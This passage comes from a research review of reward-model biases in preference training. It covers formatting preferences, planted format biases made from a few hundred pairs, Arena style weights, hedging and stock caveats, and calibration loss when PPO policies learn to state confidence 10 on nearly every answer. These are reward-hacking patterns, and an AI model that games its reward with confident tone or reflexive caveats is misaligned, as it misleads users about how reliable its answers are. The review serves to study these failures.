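which comes to 0.19 here. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.019. If a list adds 0.41 to the reward, the bonus that matched a 60% win rate in the earlier length example, the average reward rises by 0.12. The policy gains more than six times what it pays.

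### Judges agree about bold and disagree about emojis

Zhang and colleagues studied length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They first compared the winning and losing answers in existing datasets. In about 50,000 human votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning answers and 15.8% of losing ones. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model often used as a judge, tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, while people did not.

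Those answers differed in content as well as format. To isolate format, the researchers took answers that contained a pattern and made copies without it, making 200 pairs for each pattern. With ties counted as half a win, the formatted version would win half the time if the judge ignored format.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
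| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97% | 77.8% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

All six judges favor bold text, but their preferences on emojis vary widely. Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, is an exception on bold because the reward implied by its training favored the bold version only 37.5% of the time.

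These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large it is. A reward model gives each answer an exact score, so even a tiny bonus for bold would make the bolded answer win nearly every pair in which nothing else differs. An example with GPT-4 gives a better idea of the preference's size. Two answers correctly calculated the shadow of a 60-meter building, and GPT-4 ranked the second higher because it was slightly more rigorous. When the researchers bolded parts of the first answer, GPT-4 ranked it above the second.

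### A few hundred pairs can teach the bias

Zhang and colleagues then planted a bias in the training data. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, and removed the samples that contained the formatting pattern. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was identical except that it lacked the pattern. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on the matched pairs.

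| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Even 0.70% of this dataset is at most about 500 pairs. So few are enough because the two answers in a planted pair differ only in format, and the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by scoring the format higher. No other pair in the data contained the pattern, so none offset this effect. Ordinary datasets contain many lists, in both preferred and rejected answers, and the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect there.

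This differs from the length bias in WebGPT, where the reward model relied on length even though the shorter answer won in thousands of pairs. Here the reward model learned the pattern in the only relevant labels it had.

### From the reward model to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With a reward model trained on both planted biases, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so it can only select formats that the policy already uses.

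Training can go much further. Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold and trained it against the same reward model in three ways: offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the policy trained on the best and worst of each five. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and used the latest policy to write new answers for each round. The table also includes two models that other developers trained from the same starting model, using reward models without planted pairs.

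| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Score on grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 |
| Iterative DPO, no planted pairs | 41.5% | 48.7% | 82.1 |
| PPO, no planted pairs | 7.9% | 57.4% | 74.1 |

Under iterative DPO, bold text became more than 70 times as common, while the math score rose by less than four points. The last two rows show that formatting can also spread without deliberate tampering, but they don't show why, because those reward models learned from larger and more varied datasets.

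Bold and length spread somewhat differently. Answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so a policy gets feedback on length from the start. Bold was rare in the starting model. If it appeared at random, only about 2% of prompts would have a bold answer among five. That share rises to 19% when 4% of answers use bold, and to 79% when 27% do. Each round of iterative DPO therefore gives the reward model more chances to reward bold, while offline DPO keeps using answers from the starting model. In the terms Langosco and colleagues used for the maze and key games, bold begins as a sparse proxy and becomes denser as the policy adopts it.

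As with length, the policy learned to produce what the reward model scored highly. In the experiments with planted biases, the researchers had put the fault in the labels.

### How much format counts in public votes

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. In August 2024 its operators added format to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

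P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here s is a model's strength, and the four z terms compare the two answers' length in tokens and number of lists, headers and bold phrases. For a feature f, z is (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A 40-token answer therefore counts as much longer than a 20-token one, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens count as nearly equal. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights γ together from the votes.

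*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reports new weights for the same site, now including emojis and tone. The newest comparable figures come from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten AI agents each trained a chat model and people compared the results in two rounds of voting.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
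|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 | not included | not included |

A weight of 0.249 means that a length advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28. The 2024 weight for lists multiplies the odds by only 1.03. On Chatbot Arena, length had by far the largest effect, and emojis had almost none.

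In the RSI Arena votes, lists had about as much weight as length. These estimates are rough because they rest on 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, but the 95% intervals for lists (0.118 to 0.485 and 0.065 to 0.366) both lie above Chatbot Arena's values. The weight for bold text was clearly positive in one round and indistinguishable from zero in the other.

A third ordering comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 votes and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length and 1.7% for lists. They scaled the features differently from the table, so only the order can be compared.

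Some of this disagreement comes from the method. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, and the regression divides the credit among features that occur together. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

A positive weight does not prove that voters are biased either, since better answers may also be better organized. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. If formatting were only a distraction, correcting for it should bring the rankings closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by comparing both rankings of 38 models with a broad index of capabilities. The index had a correlation of 0.72 with the raw ranking and 0.70 with the corrected one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

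### When lists go with the rejected answer

The studies so far tested features the researchers had chosen in advance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for features. They showed a language model examples from a dataset without their labels and asked it to propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. Their program then tested which patterns correlated with a label and kept those that still did on a second part of the data.

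They ran this search on RewardBench 2, the collection of better and worse answers that Fein and colleagues also used. It found length and format cues without being told to look for them, but their direction varied between parts of the benchmark. The approximate percentages below are derived from the paper's odds ratios.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | Odds ratio | Answers with the pattern | Answers without it |
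|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 6.39 | 82% rejected | 42% rejected |
| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | 6.11 | 81% rejected | 41% rejected |
| Focus | At least 3 bold sections | 3.50 | 81% rejected | 55% rejected |
| Factuality | Section headers | 2.83 | 47% chosen | 24% chosen |
| Ties | Bulleted list under 10 words | 4.35 | 56% chosen | 23% chosen |

In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

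The Focus result links format to labels, but in the opposite direction from the bias that Zhang and colleagues documented, in which judges favor lists and bold text. Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless present it as independent support for that bias. A reward model trained on data like Focus could learn to penalize lists, just as newer reward models penalize wordy math solutions.

It is unknown whether a reward model would learn this, since Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test one on these patterns. In their experiments with text classifiers, some strong patterns in the data had no measurable effect on the trained model. The Focus pattern could also come from how the benchmark's makers obtained the rejected answers, rather than from readers objecting to lists.

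### A sound preference in the wrong place

Format is useful for studying misgeneralization because researchers can change it while keeping the content fixed. They can turn a list into prose with nearly the same words, whereas halving an answer's length usually removes information. They can also tell more easily where a format belongs. For example, a numbered list suits instructions for assembling a bookcase but would look odd in a letter of condolence.

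The French votes suggest that people's preferences depend on the task. Zilinskas and colleagues found that more list items were associated with 14.4% higher odds of winning when the user wanted an explanation, but had no clear effect when the user wanted advice. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Bold text mattered much less in conversations of several turns (7.4%) than after a single question (30.1%). The split by task is tentative because it relies on unvalidated keyword rules that left about a third of the prompts unsorted.

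If these differences are real, a policy that uses lists everywhere may have learned from labels that correctly favor lists on prompts where they help, then wrongly applied that preference to other prompts. That is closer to the maze example than anything in the evidence on length.

To show this, researchers would need pairs with the same content as a list and as prose, on many kinds of prompts, and judgments from people about which version is better. Zhang and colleagues kept the content fixed but used only models as judges, while the arenas have human judges but let the content vary. Suppose people preferred the list for the bookcase and the prose for the letter:

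- If the reward model scored the list higher in both cases, the reward model would have misgeneralized.
- If the reward model scored the prose higher for the letter and the policy wrote a list anyway, the policy would have misgeneralized, like the mouse that ran to the empty corner.

If people preferred the list even in the letter, there would be no overextension to explain. The closest equivalent of the maze experiment would be to train a reward model only on prompts where people prefer lists, train a policy against it on the same prompts, and then test both on prompts where people prefer prose.

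## Does preference training teach models to hedge or to sound certain?

Preference training has mostly made models' answers longer, with more lists and bold text. It has not consistently increased or decreased hedging, partly because the word covers three different habits.

### Three habits with one name

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. A plain answer would be "About four days." A hedged answer could take any of these forms:

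- *Stated uncertainty*: "Probably about four days, but I'm not sure, because official guidelines differ."
- *Stock caveat*: "About four days. Always follow food safety guidelines, and see a doctor if you feel unwell."
- *Broad claim*: "That depends on how you cooked and stored it."

Stated uncertainty helps readers judge how far to trust an answer. Researchers can also check it, since the answers a model marks as uncertain should be wrong more often than the ones it gives confidently. The stock caveat doesn't make the claim about four days any less firm. The broad claim is almost certainly true, but only because it is so vague, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether to eat the rice.

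Some recent evaluations distinguish between forms of hedging. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses one program to count hedging words and another to detect disclaimers. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) credits phrases such as "I'm not fully sure" but not filler that leaves certainty unchanged. It also credits "it depends", so it mixes stated uncertainty with broad claims.

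### Labelers dislike doubt more than they like certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the stage of training at which models start to sound certain. They asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and indicate how sure they were, then counted *strengtheners*, such as "I'm certain it's", and *weakeners*, such as "I think it's". In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2 also changed from mostly weakeners in its base version to mostly strengtheners in its chat version, although the chat version had been trained on example answers as well as with RLHF.

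Zhou and colleagues next examined the preference data behind an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Labelers slightly disfavored strengtheners, which the researchers had expected them to favor. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, labelers chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

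The reward model ranked the three styles in the same order, but with much larger gaps. On questions about capital cities, it gave answers with plain openings an average score of 4.03, those with strengtheners 0.82 and those with weakeners −1.86. Putting these averages into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the plain version a 99.7% chance of beating the weakened one. A preference for length can't explain this, because "I'm not sure, but maybe it's" is longer than "It's". The test is somewhat artificial, though, since real answers differ in much more than their openings.

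Labelers may also be partly right to disfavor doubt. In the multiple-choice test, answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and answers with weakeners only 32%. If labelers can spot wrong answers, they will reject more of the doubtful ones even if they have nothing against doubt. Zhou and colleagues did not control for correctness in the preference data, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the preference comes from a dislike of doubt itself.

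A policy can satisfy such labels by leaving out expressions of doubt, without adding phrases like "I'm certain". Readers will still take the plain statement as confident. When 25 participants saw only the opening of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, they relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that opened with an expression of doubt.

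### Confident errors get past the labelers

Labelers who want to reward only correct answers still have to notice the mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how well people do this. They had five language models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers more carefully themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

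| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by error rate in the reverse of the researchers' order. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers and the most in the authoritative ones. The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones.

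The researchers' rates are rough because they checked only 300 answers across these three conditions and two others that varied language complexity. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on authoritative answers is much too large for that. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they may have contained fewer errors because they claimed less, as the broad claim about the rice did.

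The same bias could affect overall preferences. Assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings from a separate group, and the cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since good answers may simply seem more assertive. But in an earlier experiment they found that factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did. A policy that learned an authoritative tone from such labels would be doing well on a faulty reward, as the robotic hand did.

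### What happens when confidence is a number

Tone is hard to vary without also changing content. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of finished answers. They took the answers from RewardBench, a collection of better and worse answers to the same prompts, and told the reward model that the number expressed confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Each answer appeared once with a random high number (7 to 10) and once with a random low one (0 to 3).

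The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high confidence scores on both good and bad answers, when they should have favored low scores on the bad ones. The models included ArmoRM, which was also one of the judges in the formatting tests, and a model trained with DPO. Attaching a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse answer made the models choose the worse answer much more often. The bias was weaker but still present when no instruction explained the confidence scale.

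The rejected answer in a RewardBench pair is not always false. One was a reasonable account of how to clean a car, which might have justified high confidence. But if a reward model favors high confidence scores on every answer, its preference does not depend on whether the confidence is justified.

Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no numerical confidence scores, so this bias probably doesn't come from labels on those scores. The reward model may have extended a preference for confident wording to a format absent from its training data. That would be reward-model misgeneralization, though the experiment doesn't show where the preference came from. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists confidence among the superficial attributes that reward models can favor.

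Leng and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and measured their *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps to get the calibration error. A model whose stated confidence is 9 out of 10 but which is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0.2.

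The next table gives the calibration error for Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. In the runs "with requests", a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence level, while none of the prompts in ordinary PPO did. The fifth column is 1 minus the accuracy of the model in the fourth column, which is the calibration error that model would have had if it had always given a confidence of 10.

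| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with requests | If it always said 10 | With requests and a corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| Science exams | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.121 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.559 | 0.399 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
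| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.499 | 0.385 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for one model the calibration error fell on four of the six tests. Accuracy rose on those four, which reduces the error even if the model stays just as confident. For a second model, Mistral-7B, the error rose on five of the six.

The result is much clearer in the runs with requests. The fourth and fifth columns are almost identical, so the policy must have given 10 nearly every time. Its confidence had also become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On all six tests, the chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was between 0.50 and 0.52. When training included requests for a confidence score, the policy seems to have learned to give the number that the reward model scored highest.

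The last column comes from a reward model trained further on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it favored high confidence on the better answer in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. Policies trained against it had lower calibration error on every test and similar accuracy. Changing only the reward model changed what the policy learned, which suggests that the policy had been optimizing its reward competently.

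*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found no such rise under ordinary training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained against a recent Skywork reward model, and its stated confidence stayed at the starting level unless length was also penalized. This is compatible with the results from Leng and colleagues if the training prompts seldom asked for a confidence level, because the reward model would then have had few confidence statements to score. The Llama model was also a finished chat model before the experiment, so earlier training may have raised its confidence.

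### Where do stock caveats come from?

Stock caveats can appear in answers that are otherwise very confident. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat how to make sloe gin, its answer included warnings that this might be illegal in some places and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients, followed by a recommendation for the safe and legal alternatives on the market. When they told it to be authoritative, its answer began a recipe very confidently but still included advice to consult a medical professional before drinking any alcohol.

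The comparison with Command 52B doesn't show whether RLHF caused Llama 2's warnings. Command 52B, a Cohere model trained without RLHF, gave only a recipe. But the researchers ran Llama 2 with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's question, containing instructions to be safe and to avoid harmful, dangerous or illegal content. They ran Command with Cohere's own undisclosed template. The warnings could therefore have come from the system prompt, from example answers in Meta's safety training or from preference labels.

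The evidence that preference labels teach models to add warnings is weak. If harmlessness labels strongly favored added warnings, training on them should lengthen answers, but it did not in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues. But high scores for short refusals could have hidden a preference for warnings in other answers.

Written instructions are a more obvious source of hedging, because they can ask for it directly. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested a typical legal or compliance instruction, which told models to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may" and "might". Measured performance fell by about 26% for both a Llama and a Qwen model, although the instruction didn't limit the length or depth of their answers. The paper attributes this drop to training that had tied the models' factual knowledge to assertive ways of writing. If so, a company that adds such an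 instruction to a model trained to sound certain may get worse answers as well as more cautious ones.

Rubrics can also give credit for caveats. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how 25 models respond to people in crisis, and its rubrics include criteria for disclaimers. These criteria were initially added to every rubric automatically from a standard menu, and clinicians then cut some of them. The rubrics are used only for evaluation. If a developer used similar criteria as a training reward, a policy could earn points by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, which would be a flaw in the rubric.

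None of these studies compared the number of caveats before and after preference training under the same instructions, so we can't say whether preference training adds stock caveats or, if it does, how many.

### Current models do both

The clearest recent measurements come from *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. The researchers asked each question in full and again with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then rated how the answers expressed uncertainty.

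The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. But the wording gave readers little warning:

- 75.3% of all wrong answers contained no hedge.
- Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, and wrong answers to complete questions 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.
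- Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or the assumption that the model had made.

Hedges carried some information when they appeared, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without a hedge. But hedges were too rare to be of much use. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one sounds less certain only 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

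The same models included safety caveats in 90.8% of answers to 50 harmless questions with a safety aspect, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia. Many of these caveats were surely appropriate, since answering the bleach question more or less requires a warning. The rate was 94.4% for self-described physicians and 89.6% for self-described researchers, neither clearly different from the rate for anonymous users. If the caveats depended on what the reader needed to be told, physicians would presumably get fewer of them.

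*DistressBench*, by contrast, found that most models left out caveats its rubrics required, even though the conversations involved people in crisis. The median model met only 8.3% of the disclaimer criteria, while the best met 84.6%. Some of these criteria may have been unnecessary, and the disclaimers they covered differed from the warnings that Sadi and colleagues counted. But such a wide range suggests that the number of caveats depends heavily on individual developers' choices and isn't a fixed result of preference training.

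Confident guessing may also have a cause outside preference labels. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests that score only accuracy encourage models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Training on problems with checkable answers often uses the same scoring, which would teach a model to guess even if every preference label were perfect. The behavior of the five models fits this account, but Sadi and colleagues observed only finished models and did not test what caused the behavior.

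### Two proxies with opposite effects

In ordinary writing, a confident tone is a reasonable clue to correctness and caveats are a reasonable clue to care, since people who sound sure often know the subject and people who add warnings have often thought about the risks. But both are much easier to produce than the correctness or care they suggest. A reward that favors a confident tone will reduce hedging, while one that favors caveats will increase it, so "hedging bias" has no single direction.

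The two proxies, sounding certain and hedging, do not cancel out, because a policy can satisfy both by stating a doubtful claim flatly and then adding a warning at the end. This makes hedging harder to correct than length. A penalty on words such as "might" would remove honest doubt as well as empty qualification, and a bonus would encourage both.

The corner of the maze stopped being a good guide for the mouse because the researchers moved the cheese. In the experiment by Leng and colleagues, by contrast, training itself removed the link between confidence and correctness, because a policy that gives every answer a confidence score of 10 provides no information about which answers are right.

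## Does the error lie in the human labels or in the reward model?

In the experiments on length, format and stated confidence, the policies mostly learned to produce what their reward models scored highly. This shifts the search for the error back to the reward model and the labels it learned from. If a reward model favors long answers, there are three possible explanations:

- *People prefer the feature itself.* Labelers skim two answers and pick the longer one, although it is no better. The reward model learns their preference accurately.
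- *The feature helps people.* The longer answer includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, so the label is right and so is the higher score.
- *The reward model overextends a sound preference.* The labels favor long answers where the length is useful, and the reward model favors them everywhere.

Overextension is reward-model misgeneralization. It fits neither of the usual descriptions of these biases, because the labels are sound and the policy does what the reward model scores highly.

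### How a reward model can fail

Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, sorts the failures into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. *Model misspecification*, a statistical term distinct from reward misspecification, means that no setting of a model's parameters can match the process that produced the data. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, gives each answer a single score for everybody. If half the labelers want lists and half want prose, no single score can represent both groups. Casper and colleagues add that preferences depend on context and change over time, so a single reward may be the wrong way to summarize them.

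Preferences are ambiguous when the labels don't determine which reward produced them. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal a mixture of different people's rewards without further context. Real datasets do mix such preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared seven of them in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and found that Reddit users favored jokes and informal language, which labelers in two other datasets disliked. Answers that hedged by expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question won 14 percentage points less often in a dataset from Anthropic, but in another dataset, saying that the answer depends on the user's circumstances made almost no difference.

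A reward model can misgeneralize even if all the labelers agree and its formula is right. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward from wrong alternatives that fit the data equally well.

None of these categories covers a reward model that accurately learns a bad preference. In that case, the fault is in the labels.

### Longer answers usually contain more

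Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make the case that a preference for length is partly legitimate. They split the quality Q of an answer z to a prompt x into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x).

D is *desirability*, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. H is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure H by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer adds beyond what the prompt already determines.

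They tested the two parts by having GPT-4 write answers under various instructions and then judge them against its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times, which tripled their length without adding information, won less than half the time. So did answers full of broad, unrelated details, although their information mass was about the same as that of the ordinary answers. Answers that covered the topic in more detail won more than half the time.

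People also judged some of these comparisons. The table shows how often each kind of answer won, first against GPT-4's ordinary answers and then against GPT-4 answers in the same 200-word length range.

| Instruction | People | GPT-4 | People, similar length | GPT-4, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
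| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

GPT-4 liked the detailed answers only slightly more than people did, and people judged the concise answers more harshly than GPT-4 did. So people shared most of GPT-4's preference for longer answers in this test.

Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, so the scores alone don't show that the reward models were wrong.

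The argument's weak point is information mass, which doesn't measure whether the information is useful. In one example, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred an answer of nearly 600 words while people chose a much shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the question didn't require it.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question. A request to explain something "like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT, the dataset of long answers that Singhal and colleagues used, and some of the preference for length turned out to be worth keeping. An ordinary reward model agreed with 62.2% of the labels. Balancing the data to remove the preference lowered agreement to 59.1%, while letting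 the effect of length vary with the prompt raised it to 63.2%.

The ordinary model still relied on length too much. It was wrong on 19% of the pairs that Bu and colleagues classed as length-sensitive. On the pairs they classed as length-neutral, it was wrong 64% of the time, which is worse than chance. They sorted the pairs by the lengths of the winning and losing answers, so the neutral group probably consists of pairs in which the shorter answer won.

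### Changing one feature at a time

Hu and colleagues' detailed answers differed from the ordinary ones in content as well as length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature of an answer at a time: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the version with jargon mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis", while the vague version says that exercise supports health and enhances well-being.

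A language model asked to change one feature of an answer will often change others. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting each answer twice, a method from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024). The first rewrite added the feature, and the second removed it. They then compared the two rewrites and ignored the original answer. If the rewriting model tends to tidy text, it tidies both versions, so tidying is less likely to explain a difference between them.

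Reber and colleagues added typos to a movie review that began with a vowel, and a reward model scored it −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6, but only because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. GPT-4o then rewrote it again to restore the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter had no effect.

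Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The correlations between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues reported may also overstate the effect of length for this reason.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were mostly research questions about language processing. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored both versions in each pair, and three people chose between them by majority vote. The voters were crowdworkers, except on vagueness, where three of the researchers voted because the questions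 needed expertise.

The table shows how often the reward models and the voters chose the version with more of the feature, and how often they disagreed. The last column gives the disagreement rate we would expect if their choices were independent, which is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) if the reward models choose that version at rate p and the voters at rate q.

| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Disagreement | If unrelated |
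|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about 90% | about 15% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% | unknown |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% | 50% |

The reward models and people agreed about structure mainly because both nearly always chose the structured version. The reward models were only slightly better than chance at identifying the exceptions, so the low disagreement doesn't show that they could distinguish suitable lists from unsuitable ones. The paper's appendix also gives an instruction about removing flattery where the instruction for turning structured answers back into prose should be. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure result means little.

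The reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favor jargon, but they also didn't reflect people's strong dislike of it.

The disagreement rates for length and sycophancy are hard to interpret because the voters often disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. On this scale, agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three people voting at random would average 75%. The majority vote on a single pair is therefore weak evidence of what people prefer, but the overall share is more reliable. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of 89 pairs (95% interval roughly 24% to 44%), well below the reward models' 60.1%.

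People's dislike of the longer versions doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' results. Their instruction was to give a comprehensive answer, while the instruction here was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Readers seem to like added information and dislike padding, but the reward models scored answers higher for both.

Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices. But the correlations have opposite signs, so the reward models weren't simply exaggerating what people liked. People did strongly favor one of the five features, structure, but the averages don't show this.

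### The diagnosis differs by feature

To see whether the reward models could have learned these preferences from their training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs.

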